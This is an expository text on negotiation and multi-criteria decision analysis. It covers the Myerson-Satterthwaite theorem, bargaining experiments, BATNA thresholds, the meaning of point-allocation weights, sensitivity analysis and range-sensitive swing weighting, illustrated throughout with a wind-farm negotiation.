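Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure a mediator could design would achieve higher expected gains in this example, as long as either party can refuse to take part. More generally, they proved that if the ranges of possible limits for the buyer and seller overlap, no procedure can satisfy four conditions at once: the parties trade whenever both could gain, honesty is each party's best policy, neither party expects a loss, and no outside money is needed.

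The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed offers. If the parties gave their limits to a coordinator, the coordinator could haggle for them exactly as they would have done in equilibrium. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by haggling differently, which equilibrium rules out. Honest sealed reports can therefore produce any outcome that the parties could reach in equilibrium by haggling, so it is enough to prove the theorem for honest sealed reports.

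Suppose the buyer pays whatever the seller asks, and the seller receives whatever the buyer offers. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so honesty is best. But if the buyer's limit is £70 and the seller's is £40, the buyer pays £40, the seller receives £70, and somebody else has to provide the other £30. In the example with limits from £0 to £100, Myerson and Satterthwaite's smallest possible subsidy averages £16.67 per pair, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth.

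Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception to their theorem in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither party has a reason to lie. The exception disappears if the limits could also fall anywhere in between, however unlikely that is. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem also depends on a standard assumption about how people value money, and that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough.

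Bargaining over more than one issue can also help. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who bargain over two assets and can also pay each other money. If one party owns both assets and they are worth more together than separately, the efficient outcome never splits them, so the parties are in effect trading a single object and the impossibility returns. But if each party owns one asset, efficient trade becomes possible, because completing the pair can be worth more to a buyer than a single asset is worth to its owner. When the assets are worth less together than separately, efficient trade is possible only if one party starts with both. In all these cases the value of the pair differs from the sum of its parts, so an additive score sheet couldn't represent it.

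The wind-farm talks don't fit the theorem exactly, since the parties choose from a short list and can't adjust the payment freely. But the residents face the same temptation as the seller, and the mediator has no obvious source of subsidy.

### How people behave

Radner and Schotter ran eight bargaining experiments with sealed offers. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports that their subjects captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved broadly in line with Chatterjee and Samuelson's theoretical equilibrium.

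People also exaggerate when they have nothing to gain from it. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, gave 40 students the roles of buyer and seller for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Sellers' limits ranged from 0 to 100 and buyers' from 0 to 200. The experimenters subsidized each deal, so that the buyer in effect paid what the seller asked and the seller received what the buyer offered. They told players that their own offer affected whether a deal took place but not what they earned from it.

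In earlier experiments without the subsidy, sellers asked for at least five units more than their limit in 81 per cent of rounds, and for exactly their limit in 2.5 per cent. With the subsidy and the plain instructions, these figures were 41 and 22 per cent. Buyers still made clearly low offers in 45 per cent of rounds, down from 68. Some of these offers were harmless, because a buyer with a limit above 100 could safely offer anything over 100. Pairs struck deals in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with 54 per cent without the subsidy, but still missed about one in nine of the deals they would have made if both sides had been honest.

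The students became more honest with practice, so some of their exaggeration was probably a habit from ordinary bargaining, where asking for more than your minimum usually makes sense. The computer also gave them their exact limits, whereas villagers who have to guess their chances at an inquiry can exaggerate without quite admitting it to themselves.

Talking before making offers seems to help buyers and sellers. In *How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues found that pairs who talked first did better than the best theoretical equilibrium, especially when they talked face to face, because they used the conversation to coordinate their offers.

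Negotiators also misjudge each other's limits. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (Larrick and Wu, 2007) reports three studies in which people consistently underestimated the range of deals both sides would accept, and so overestimated their own share of the gains. The Program on Negotiation's *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?* illustrates how this happens with a story about Jill, who sells a used car for $2,450 but would have accepted $2,300. She thinks the buyer would have paid at most $2,500, so she believes she got 75 per cent of the gains. The buyer probably doesn't realise that she would have accepted $150 less, or he would have held out for it.

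Larrick and Wu argue that negotiators correct their estimate of the other side's threshold when it is too low, but not when it is too high. Suppose the residents would settle for 50. A developer who thinks their threshold is 30 will make offers that they reject, and will soon learn that it is higher. One who thinks it is 65 will offer 65, the residents will accept, and the developer will never find out that they would have taken less.

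### When thresholds move

A threshold should change when the BATNA does. Suppose the developer learns during the talks that its chance of permission at the other site has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. Its threshold drops to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40. The package worth 70 and 65 is still acceptable, but the Nash rule now selects the one worth 60 and 80. The developer would lose 10 points by telling the mediator the bad news, so it has a good reason to keep quiet. It would report good news at once, and could also make up good news.

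With more than two parties, thresholds can shift because of what the others agree among themselves. *BATNA Basics* imagines four siblings deciding the future of a family business. Once three of them want to dissolve it, the fourth can no longer count on keeping it running if the talks fail. (Six-party exercises also need a rule for how many parties must accept.)

Other changes to the threshold are less justified. The guide reports Francesca Gino and Deepak Malhotra's finding that the more negotiators had spent on developing an alternative, the more entitled they felt to a good deal. The developer may feel this way after paying for surveys at the other site, but that money is gone whether or not it signs, so it shouldn't change its threshold. The Program on Negotiation's online explanation warns of the opposite error, lowering a limit unnecessarily because of an expectation that the opponent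 will be tough.

A party can protect itself from these errors by writing down how it reached its threshold. If the residents record the 55 per cent chance and the 5 points for legal fees, they can check during the talks whether either figure has changed. If neither has, the threshold should stay at 50. A party that changes its issue weights also has to score its BATNA again, because the old threshold was based on the old weights.

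Mediators can ask for sealed thresholds before the talks begin. This stops a party from raising its threshold whenever the other side makes a concession, and neither party has to reveal a weak position to its opponent. The parties still have a reason to exaggerate, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to confidential reports. The mediator should also have no financial interest in the deal. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with limits from £0 to £100, a profit-maximizing broker arranges a trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least £50, twice the gap that would be best for the traders.

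The parties could instead tell each other their BATNAs and offer evidence. The residents might show the developer their lawyer's opinion. But openness may favour the stronger side. In *Knowledge of Opponents’ Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, Wong (2015) varied what people in a simulated job negotiation knew about each other's BATNAs. When the side with the better BATNA knew the other's, it claimed more, and the agreements became less efficient.

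A mediator can also avoid asking for thresholds. She proposes one package, each party privately answers yes or no, and she announces only whether both said yes. If this is the last proposal, a party gains nothing by refusing a package that beats its BATNA. The equivalent in a sale is a price fixed in advance. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that such a price can capture at least half the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. With limits spread evenly from £0 to £100, a fixed price of £50 captures 75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the sealed offers. The mediator at the wind farm would have to choose her package without knowing either threshold, and if she chose badly, the parties would miss a deal that both wanted. They may also suspect that she has a second proposal ready, which would give each a reason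 to refuse the first.

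## What a number of points measures

The Nash rule for choosing a package multiplies points, and a party that scores an uncertain BATNA averages them. Both calculations make sense only if the points measure how much the party wants each outcome. A party that gives one issue 40 points and another 20 presumably cares more about the first, but it may not care exactly twice as much, and it may never have considered what "twice as much" would mean.

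### Four readings of 40 and 20

Researchers who use point allocation disagree about what the numbers mean. Collewet and Koster reviewed experiments in which people divide points among whole alternatives. Suppose someone divides 100 points among four possible sites for a wind farm, giving 40 to A, 30 to B, 20 to C and 10 to D. If q is a site's points and V is how much the person values it, researchers could read the answers in four ways:

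| Reading | Equation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Order | V(A) > V(C) if q(A) > q(C) | The person prefers A to C |
| Choice probability | P(A over C) = q(A) / [q(A) + q(C)] | The person would choose A over C two times out of three |
| Difference | V(A) − V(C) = k × [q(A) − q(C)], with k a positive constant | A's lead over C is twice C's lead over D |
| Ratio | V(A) / V(C) = q(A) / q(C) | A is worth twice as much as C |

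Interpreting points as choice probabilities assumes that people aren't entirely sure what they prefer. Collewet and Koster take the argument from Hauser and Shugan's *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference* (1980). If a person hands out points one at a time, giving each to whichever of two alternatives, A or B, seems better at that moment, A's share of the points estimates how often the person would choose A. Other researchers ask for the probabilities outright, because a survey never describes an alternative completely. Someone might report a two-thirds chance of choosing site A because they don't yet know what the ground is like.

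Economists often turn such probabilities into values with the logit model, a standard model of choice, in which V(A) − V(C) = ln[q(A) / q(C)]. A's lead over C then equals C's lead over D, because A has twice as many points as C, and C has twice as many as D. Under the difference reading, A's lead over C is twice as large as C's lead over D. Two researchers could therefore take the same answers and disagree about whether replacing D with C would improve the outcome as much as replacing C with A. The logit formula also puts a site with no points infinitely far behind the others, whereas the difference reading treats zero like any other number of points.

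Health economists mostly use differences. In *Constant-Sum Paired Comparisons for Eliciting Stated Preferences*, for example, Skedgel and Regier (2015) treat the gap between two shares of a budget as proportional to the gap in value. Marketing researchers have used ratios to predict which brands people will buy. One study of donor livers analysed the same allocations both ways. Collewet and Koster observe that most of the health studies don't state their assumptions about how people answer.

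Hauser and Shugan devised statistical tests of which reading fits a person's answers, but the readings are hard to tell apart when preferences are moderate. Suppose someone compares sites two at a time and splits the points 60 to 40 between A and B, and again between B and C. They should then split A and C 70 to 30 if they answer in differences and 69 to 31 if they answer in ratios, but nobody answers precisely enough to reveal a one-point gap. The predictions differ clearly only when preferences are strong. Two splits of 75 to 25 imply 100 to 0 for differences and 90 to 10 for ratios. *On Statistical Testing for Intransitivity in Multiattribute Consumer Preference Surveys* adds that in one of the more popular schemes, testing for the right reading often biases the analysis that follows.

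The choice of reading also affects whether a party can add its scores. Hauser and Shugan assume that people splitting points between two alternatives ignore any feature the alternatives share. They show that the values of an alternative's features must then combine by addition under the difference reading and by multiplication under the ratio reading.

The developer's score sheet shows why. With 12 turbines and a medium payment, a package scores 90 with long working hours and 85 with medium hours. With 6 turbines and a high payment, the scores are 15 and 10. Long hours add 5 points more than medium hours in both pairs, as they should if the developer ignores what the packages in each pair have in common. But if the developer split 100 points between the packages in each pair in proportion to their scores, the split would be 51 to 49 for the first pair and 60 to 40 for the second.

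### Applying the readings to issues

Not all of these readings apply to issues, because an issue isn't an alternative that anyone could choose on its own. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) argues that preference scores, like times measured without a fixed starting point, have no absolute zero. If that is right, calling a package with 80 points twice as good as one with 40 makes no sense, because listing a worse option would move the zero and change the ratio.

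Issue weights escape this objection because each one is already a difference, between the party's best and worst options on the issue. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, but a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10. In the same way, 40 and 20 can mean that going from worst to best on issue A is worth twice as much as going from worst to best on issue B:

w(A) / w(B) = [v(A's best) − v(A's worst)] / [v(B's best) − v(B's worst)]

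A score sheet needs the weights to have this meaning. If the developer knew only their order, it couldn't work out how much extra payment it should accept for three more turbines.

Treating the points as probabilities would be worse. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure that the turbines matter more to it than the payment, but thinks the difference is small. If it expresses its confidence by giving the turbines 95 points and the payment 5, the turbines will count as 19 times as important on the score sheet.

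Collewet and Koster also raise the possibility that people spread their points because they like variety. This is sensible for a shopper who will buy several brands over a year. A negotiator might similarly treat the 100 points as a budget of effort and give every issue a few to avoid neglecting any. The weights would then be more equal than the party's real stakes.

Some critics doubt that anyone can measure how strongly people prefer things. *Preference intensity measurement* (1989) notes that critics had called the idea meaningless for sixty years, but attributes much of the controversy to poor procedures. It proposes that a good procedure should let people's actual choices confirm the differences they express. *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* recommends asking people to compare pairs of pairs by judging which of two improvements is bigger.

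The developer can check its weights by comparing two deals. Leaving out the working hours, which are the same in both, its sheet gives 65 points to 9 turbines with a low payment and 60 to 12 turbines with a high payment, so it should prefer the smaller farm. If it would actually choose the larger one, either the weights of 60 and 25 or the scores within the issues are wrong. If the scores are right, the turbines must weigh more than three times as much as the payment.

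### What the fixed total does to the answers

Across a group of people, the fixed total pushes the correlations between weights below zero. Because the total never varies, the covariances of any one weight with all the others must cancel out its own variance:

Σ Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −Var(wᵢ), summing over every issue j other than i

If n weights with a fixed total all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −1/(n − 1). It is −1 for two issues, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. Some pairs can correlate positively, but then others must correlate more negatively.

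Suppose the developer surveys the villagers and finds that those who give more points to the payment give fewer to working hours. Villagers who cared about everything to different degrees could produce this pattern without being split into one camp that wants money and another that wants quiet. Separate ratings for each issue could show that some people care a lot about both the payment and working hours, but rescaling each person's ratings to add up to 100 would remove that information.

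An issue's weight can also change because the stake in another issue has changed. If the price of electricity falls and the developer's stake in the turbines drops from £6 million to £4 million, the developer's weights change from 60, 25 and 15 to 50, 31 and 19. An agent who compared the two sheets might think that the developer had become more worried about the payment, although it still has £2.5 million at stake there.

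Adding something to the list lowers the points of everything already on it, but the pattern depends on how people answer. Collewet and Koster derive a formula for people who report differences. With J alternatives and Q points, alternative k gets

q(k) = V(k) − [V(1) + … + V(J) − Q] / J

so a new alternative takes the same number of points from each of the others. If the person choosing among four wind-farm sites discovers a fifth, E, with a value of 25, the points change from 40, 30, 20 and 10 to 35, 25, 15 and 5, with 20 for E. Someone who reports ratios would answer 32, 24, 16, 8 and 20.

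When the parties add an issue, the weights of the existing issues should shrink in proportion. Suppose they add a fourth issue, a deposit to pay for removing the turbines, and the developer has £2.5 million at stake on it. The deposit gets 20 points and the other weights become 48, 20 and 12, so the turbines still get 2.4 times as many points as the payment. If the developer instead took the 20 points equally from the three old issues, their weights would be about 53, 18 and 8. The turbines would then get 2.9 times as many points as the payment, and a developer using the sheet would judge trades between the two differently.

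### Point allocation and free rating

An alternative is free rating, in which people score each issue separately, perhaps from 0 to 100, and an analyst then rescales the scores to add up to 100. (Many papers call this "direct rating", though papers on Inspire use that name for the 100-point procedure.) In a series of experiments reported in *Judging Relative Importance*, Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997) found that the two methods produced very different sets of weights.

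Free ratings and point allocation differ in how quickly the weights fall from the most important item to the least. According to *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments* (1999), free ratings fall in nearly equal steps, while allocated points drop steeply at first and then level off. Problems that naturally involve a fixed sum, such as dividing a budget, produce the same curve as point allocation, so the fixed total seems to be the cause. This doesn't show which method is right, because people may exaggerate their top priority when points are limited or overrate minor issues when they aren't.

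In *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) had people give their weights twice, then applied both sets to simulated alternatives to check whether they led to the same choice. The two sets agreed 88 per cent of the time with free rating, but only 74 per cent with point allocation. Participants also preferred free rating.

That is a substantial difference for anyone who plans to fill in a sheet once and rely on it. *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) found that people made the same choice 91 per cent of the time if they first gave the most important item 100 and then rated the others against it, compared with 87 per cent for free rating. When they started by giving the least important item 10, the figure was 75 per cent. The study didn't test point allocation, but free rating scored almost the same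 in both studies, so point allocation probably would have come near the bottom again.

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Someone who rated every issue 50 on both occasions would be perfectly consistent, but the ratings wouldn't show a negotiator which issues mattered more. Researchers can't check importance ratings against a known right answer, so Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements elicited by direct rating*, asked people to judge the lengths of lines in bar charts. Individuals were more accurate with free rating than with point allocation. When the researchers combined many people's judgments, the two methods were equally accurate, presumably because individual errors cancelled out. Correcting for the known bias in free ratings also made them more accurate, but the same approach didn't work for point allocation.

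People can see a line but not a priority, so this evidence may not carry over fully to negotiation. But Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) found a similar gap between groups and individuals in *Does technique matter*, a study of health-care priorities. Sixty Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for deciding which treatments to fund. All of them used a five-point rating scale, and 15 also ranked the criteria and allocated points to them. The average weights from the two methods had a correlation of 0.83, but for a typical individual the correlation was only 0.50.

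Most of this disagreement may come from the way the criteria were grouped, or from people's uncertainty about what they want, rather than from point allocation. Van Til and colleagues thought that dividing 100 points among 14 criteria would be too hard, so they grouped the criteria first. Another 15 students used the five-point scale twice, once with the groups and once without, and their two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.53. The study also found that 69 per cent of the students who tried ranking and point allocation preferred them to the five-point scale, so people don't always dislike dividing points.

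The residents' group could have each member fill in a sheet and then average the points. This should reduce random errors, although it also hides any real disagreement among the members. The developer's negotiator, working alone, would do better to rate the issues freely and then rescale the ratings.

### How exact the weights have to be

Suppose the developer divides its points again a week later and gives 50 to the turbines and 35 to the payment, instead of 60 and 25. The option scores change in proportion, so 9 turbines fall from 40 to about 33 and a medium payment rises from 15 to 21. The package with the middle option on every issue now scores about 64 and overtakes the package of 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours, which falls from 70 to 60.

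The developer's threshold changes too. If the developer still deducts 10 points for the longer cable at the other site, its BATNA is now worth 57.5 points instead of 55. A package of 12 turbines, a high payment and short hours used to pass with 60 points, but now scores 50 and fails. The Nash rule now selects 12 turbines, a medium payment and short hours.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the weights on purpose to find out which conclusions survive. Here are the developer's scores for three packages:

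| Weights (turbines, payment, hours) | 12 turbines, medium payment, short hours | 12 turbines, high payment, medium hours | Middle option on every issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 20, 15 | 77 | 75 | 65 |
| 60, 25, 15 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| 55, 30, 15 | 73 | 65 | 65 |
| 50, 35, 15 | 71 | 60 | 64 |

The developer doesn't need exact weights to know that it likes the first of these packages best, but the order of the other two is much less secure. They have the same working hours, so only the turbines and the payment matter. The order reverses if the turbines weigh less than 1.8 times as much as the payment, which takes a shift of only about 5.4 points from the turbines to the payment. If 100 points still stand for £10 million, a developer with true weights of 50, 35 and 15 that wrongly chose the high-payment package over the all-middle one would lose about £430,000.

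Some researchers think it is pointless to ask for exact weights, because people don't have them in their heads. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three formulas that need only a ranking of the issues, and found them all surprisingly good at identifying the best alternative. The most accurate was the *rank order centroid*, which is the average of all the possible weights that fit the ranking. With n issues, the one ranked i gets

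w(i) = (100 / n) × [1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n]

For three issues the weights are 61, 28 and 11, which happen to be close to the developer's original 60, 25 and 15. A simpler formula, the *rank sum*, makes the weights proportional to 3, 2 and 1, which gives 50, 33 and 17.

But the two formulas rank the wind farm packages differently. With rank order centroid weights, the package of 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours scores 69, and the all-middle package scores 65. With rank-sum weights, they score 61 and 64. Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models*, show that centroid weights are a good substitute for weights from point allocation, while free ratings are better approximated by a flatter set that approaches the rank sum as the number of issues grows. The typical difference in steepness between point-allocation and free-rating weights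 is therefore big enough to change which of these packages the developer prefers.

To test the formulas, researchers usually draw "true" weights at random, rank them, and check whether weights based on the ranking pick the same alternative. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, point out that the results depend heavily on how the true weights are drawn. Centroid weights suit a simulation that divides a fixed total, and rank-sum weights suit one that draws each weight independently and then rescales them. Nobody knows which simulation is closer to how people think, which limits how far the tests can be trusted.

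Danielson and Ekenberg suggest letting people say in words how much more important one issue is than the next. If the developer says that the turbines are "clearly more important" than the payment and the payment "slightly more important" than the hours, one of their formulas gives exactly 60, 25 and 15. If it says "slightly" both times, the formula gives 52, 30 and 17, and the all-middle package moves ahead again. Words are easier to give than numbers, but the developer still has to choose between "clearly" and "slightly".

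The developer could avoid this by giving a range for each weight. *Preference Programming*, by Salo and Hämäläinen, describes methods for working with incomplete information about weights. Suppose the developer is confident only that the turbines should get between 50 and 65 points, the payment between 20 and 35, and the hours between 10 and 20. One package is safely better than another if it scores higher for every set of weights within these limits that adds up to 100. Because scores are weighted sums, only the most extreme sets need to be checked.

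In the least favourable case, with weights of 50, 30 and 20, the package of 12 turbines, a medium payment and short hours beats the all-middle package by 3.3 points, so the developer can safely prefer it. The package of 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours could be anywhere from 4.3 points behind the all-middle package to 9.7 ahead. If the choice matters, the developer should compare those two packages directly, which will also narrow the ranges. Its earlier preference for 9 turbines with a low payment over 12 with a high one means that the weight on turbines is at most three times the weight on payment. If it now prefers the package with 12 turbines and a high payment to the all-middle one, the weight on turbines must also be at least 1.8 times the weight on payment.

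Each further question takes time, and Salo and Hämäläinen also examine models for weighing the burden of asking against the harm of a poor choice. The developer can stop once the remaining uncertainty no longer affects its decision. A mediator has to check both sheets. She might propose replacing the all-middle package with 12 turbines, a medium payment and short hours, which the developer prefers throughout its ranges. But both packages score 60 for the residents, so moving a single point from hours to turbines would make the proposal worse for them. She should describe the two packages to the residents and ask which they would rather have.

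## Weights that ignore the range of options

The developer's weights of 60, 25 and 15 are right only for the options on its list. The 60 points for turbines reflect how much the developer values going from 6 turbines to 12. Decision analysts call this change, from the worst option on an issue to the best, the issue's *swing*. The question "how important are the turbines?" has no definite answer until someone states the swing. The turbines would matter less to the developer than the working hours if the choice were between 11 turbines and 12, and even more than they do now if it were between none and 12.

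People answer the question anyway. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, find this baffling and say they refuse to answer such questions themselves because they consider them meaningless. They give the example of buying a flat in London, where all the flats are cramped. Space should get a small weight, however much the buyer cares about it, because no available flat offers much more of it than the others.

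### When an option drops out

Suppose the grid company refuses to connect fewer than 9 turbines, so the parties drop the 6-turbine option. The developer's preferences haven't changed, but it now has only £2 million at stake on the turbines instead of £6 million. It still has £2.5 million at stake on the payment and £1.5 million on the hours. The total is now £6 million, so the weights should be about 33 for the turbines, 42 for the payment and 25 for the hours, which makes the payment the most important issue.

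Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule:

w′ₖ = 100 × Tₖwₖ / (T₁w₁ + T₂w₂ + … + Tₙwₙ)

Here wₖ is the old weight of issue k, w′ₖ is the new one, and Tₖ is the new swing divided by the old one. Tₖ is one-third for the turbines and 1 for the other two issues, so the new weight of the turbines is 100 × 20 / (20 + 25 + 15).

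The swings in this formula are amounts of value, not numbers of turbines. The range has halved from six turbines to three, but the last three were worth only 20 of the original 60 points, so the swing is one-third of what it was. A developer that used one-half instead would get weights of 43, 36 and 21, and would wrongly conclude that the turbines still mattered most.

A developer that doesn't adjust at all makes a bigger mistake. With 6 turbines gone, 9 is the worst option and scores zero. Here are two packages with the same working hours, leaving out the points for the hours:

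| Package | Original sheet | New range, old weights | New range, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turbines, high payment | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| 9 turbines, low payment | 65 | 25 | 42 |

The developer really prefers the second package, by £500,000. With the old weights, its sheet gives the first package more than twice as many points. No package with 9 turbines can now score more than 40, so if the developer also keeps its acceptance threshold of 55, it will reject all of them. Three of the seven packages that originally passed both parties' thresholds have 9 turbines. (The correct threshold on the new sheet is 25, because the worst package still available scored 40 on the old one, and 55 is a quarter of the way from there to 100.)

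The same news barely changes the residents' weights. Going from 12 turbines to 9 was already worth 15 of their 20 points for turbines, so their weight for turbines falls only from 20 to about 16.

### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this correction. Psychology students weighted six attributes of apartments, including the rent and the number of break-ins per year, and six attributes of possible sites for a natural gas plant. The experimenters then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for the weights again. Although the students had instructions to take ranges into account, the 20 who followed the procedure moved the weight in the right direction in only 19 of 40 cases, and by exactly the right amount in only one of those.

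The required changes were often small, and people's weights vary from one occasion to the next anyway, so this result could partly reflect noise. The second experiment was much simpler. Students saw three cars described by weight and mileage, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, and were told that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important as weight. Then an invention doubled every car's mileage. This doubled the range too, so mileage should have become four times as important as weight. But 24 of the 34 students in one group said that nothing should change, and only five gave the right answer. Another group received instructions that explained why the weights should change. Of those who then changed the weights and gave usable answers, 14 changed them in the wrong direction and seven in the right one.

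Some of those 14 may have had a good reason. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A driver thinking about fuel bills should therefore have lowered the weight of mileage. In their scoring, the experimenters treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable.

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber measured how far people adjust their weights when the range of options changes. People adjusted them less than the theory requires with both methods tested. The bias was worse when people stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

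Their index of range sensitivity compares an issue's weight with the combined weight of all the others:

index = (observed ratio − old ratio) / (correct ratio − old ratio)

The developer's old ratio for the turbines is 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the correct new ratio is 33 to 67, or 0.5. If the developer lowered the weight only to 50, the ratio would be 1 and the index would be 0.5, because the ratio would have changed by half the correct amount. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same average.

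Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, showed that how much weights respond to the range of options depends heavily on how people are asked for them. People judged job offers that differed in starting salary and days of holiday. Salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. When Fischer asked for importance weights directly, doubling the range of holidays made almost no difference, and the range sensitivity index was 0.12. The index was 0.62 when people compared the swings from worst to best on each attribute, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made trade-offs, for example by lowering the top salary until the remaining salary range mattered as much as the range of holidays.

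If the developer adjusted its weights to these degrees after losing the 6-turbine option, it would get the following:

| Degree of adjustment | Index | Turbines | Payment | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Direct importance, Fischer | 0.12 | 58 | 26 | 16 |
| Average, von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | 54 | 29 | 17 |
| Comparing swings, Fischer | 0.62 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| Trade-offs at their best, Fischer | 0.78 | 42 | 36 | 22 |
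| Full | 1 | 33 | 42 | 25 |

In every row but the last, the turbines still outweigh the payment, so the sheet ranks 12 turbines with a high payment above 9 with a low one. To get the order right, the developer would need an index above 0.875, which is higher than any of Fischer's methods achieved. These packages were deliberately chosen as a difficult case, and many decisions would come out right with a smaller adjustment. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights changed the best alternative in only three of 40 cases. But, as John and Edwards argued, weights matter more when every remaining choice involves a trade-off.

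Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, compared four methods and found the same pattern as Fischer. Weights from comparing swings or making trade-offs responded to the range significantly more than directly stated ratios did, and also more than weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare the attributes two at a time. Lin had hoped that having people evaluate the alternatives before the attributes would make them notice the ranges, but it didn't seem to help.

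*Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* tested five measures of importance, including people's own ratings, and found that all five responded to the range. This is evidence that people don't ignore ranges completely, but their response may still be too small. For one measure, which inferred importance from ratings of whole products, tripling an attribute's range had about as much effect as adding two intermediate levels, even though intermediate levels don't change what is at stake.

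Monat also counts five of six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as failures, which is harder to justify. In those experiments people rated whole alternatives, and the researchers calculated from the ratings how much of one attribute people would give up for another. That exchange rate shouldn't depend on the range. Going from 9 turbines to 12 is worth £2 million to the developer whether or not 6 is an option. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) therefore treats the stable exchange rates as good news, and is more worried by Mellers and Cooke's finding that the rates did change with the range.

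### Why importance feels fixed

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people can rank issues by importance without seeing any options because they already have a plausible range in mind. A developer who says that turbines matter most may be thinking of the wind farms it has built, and one grid company's refusal doesn't change those. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on such an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights for the ranges they had stated. Monat objects that they never asked people to give the ends of their intuitive ranges.

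People may also dislike the correction because it seems to imply that something vital is unimportant. Monat discusses an argument that safety becomes unimportant in choosing a bridge design once all the designs far exceed the safety standard. He replies that safety is still vital to the person choosing, and only the small differences in safety are unimportant. Both descriptions lead to the same small weight, but an engineer might hesitate to give safety only 2 points on a form.

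Another explanation is that feelings don't grow in proportion to quantities. Morton and Fasolo cite studies in which people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl, and Baron describes one in which people offered only 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in the risk of a road injury. Someone who relies only on their feelings about "fewer turbines" may likewise give similar weights to losing three turbines and losing six.

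### Asking about swings

*Swing weighting* asks negotiators to rate the swing from the worst to the best available option on each issue. The developer imagines the worst package still available, with 9 turbines, a high payment and short hours. If it could raise just one issue to its best option, it would choose the payment, so it gives that swing 100. It gives the swing from 9 turbines to 12 a rating of 80, because that is worth 80 per cent as much, and the swing from short to long hours a rating of 60. Rescaled to add up to 100, these ratings give the correct weights of 42 for the payment, 33 for the turbines and 25 for the hours.

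If 6 turbines had still been on the list, the developer would have raised the turbines first and given them 100, with about 42 for the payment and 25 for the hours. Those ratings produce the original 60, 25 and 15.

Swing weighting can still involve dividing 100 points. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, describes two versions. In both, people first rank the swings, then either divide a fixed total among them or rate each one against the top swing. The method depends on assigning points to stated changes rather than to the names of issues. Inspire collects the issue weights one screen before it lists the options, so users have to remember the ranges or, more likely, do without them.

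Some studies elicit weights both with and without reference to the range of each criterion. For *Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016*, experts divided 100 points among the criteria without considering their levels. They also scored scenarios in which one criterion was at its most serious level and all the others were at their least serious. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a study in which 25 Russian health officials ranked drug-funding criteria differently under swing weighting than when they rated each criterion separately out of 10. The ranges may not explain all of that difference, because the response scales also differed.

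Swing weighting gives each weight a definite meaning, and it produced a much higher index than direct questions in Fischer's study, but it doesn't remove the bias. Baron asked 53 people what is essentially a swing question: how the difference between paying $90 and $100 for a CD player compared with the difference between travelling for 30 minutes and 90 minutes. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16. When the price difference was $20 and the time difference was half an hour, the implied value of an hour rose to $24. It would have quadrupled if people had ignored the ranges completely, and stayed the same if they had taken full account of them.

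The implied value of an hour was also higher when the purchase was a television that cost three times as much. Baron thinks people judge a saving as a proportion of the total, so a company negotiating a very large contract could easily give too little weight to a £100,000 difference.

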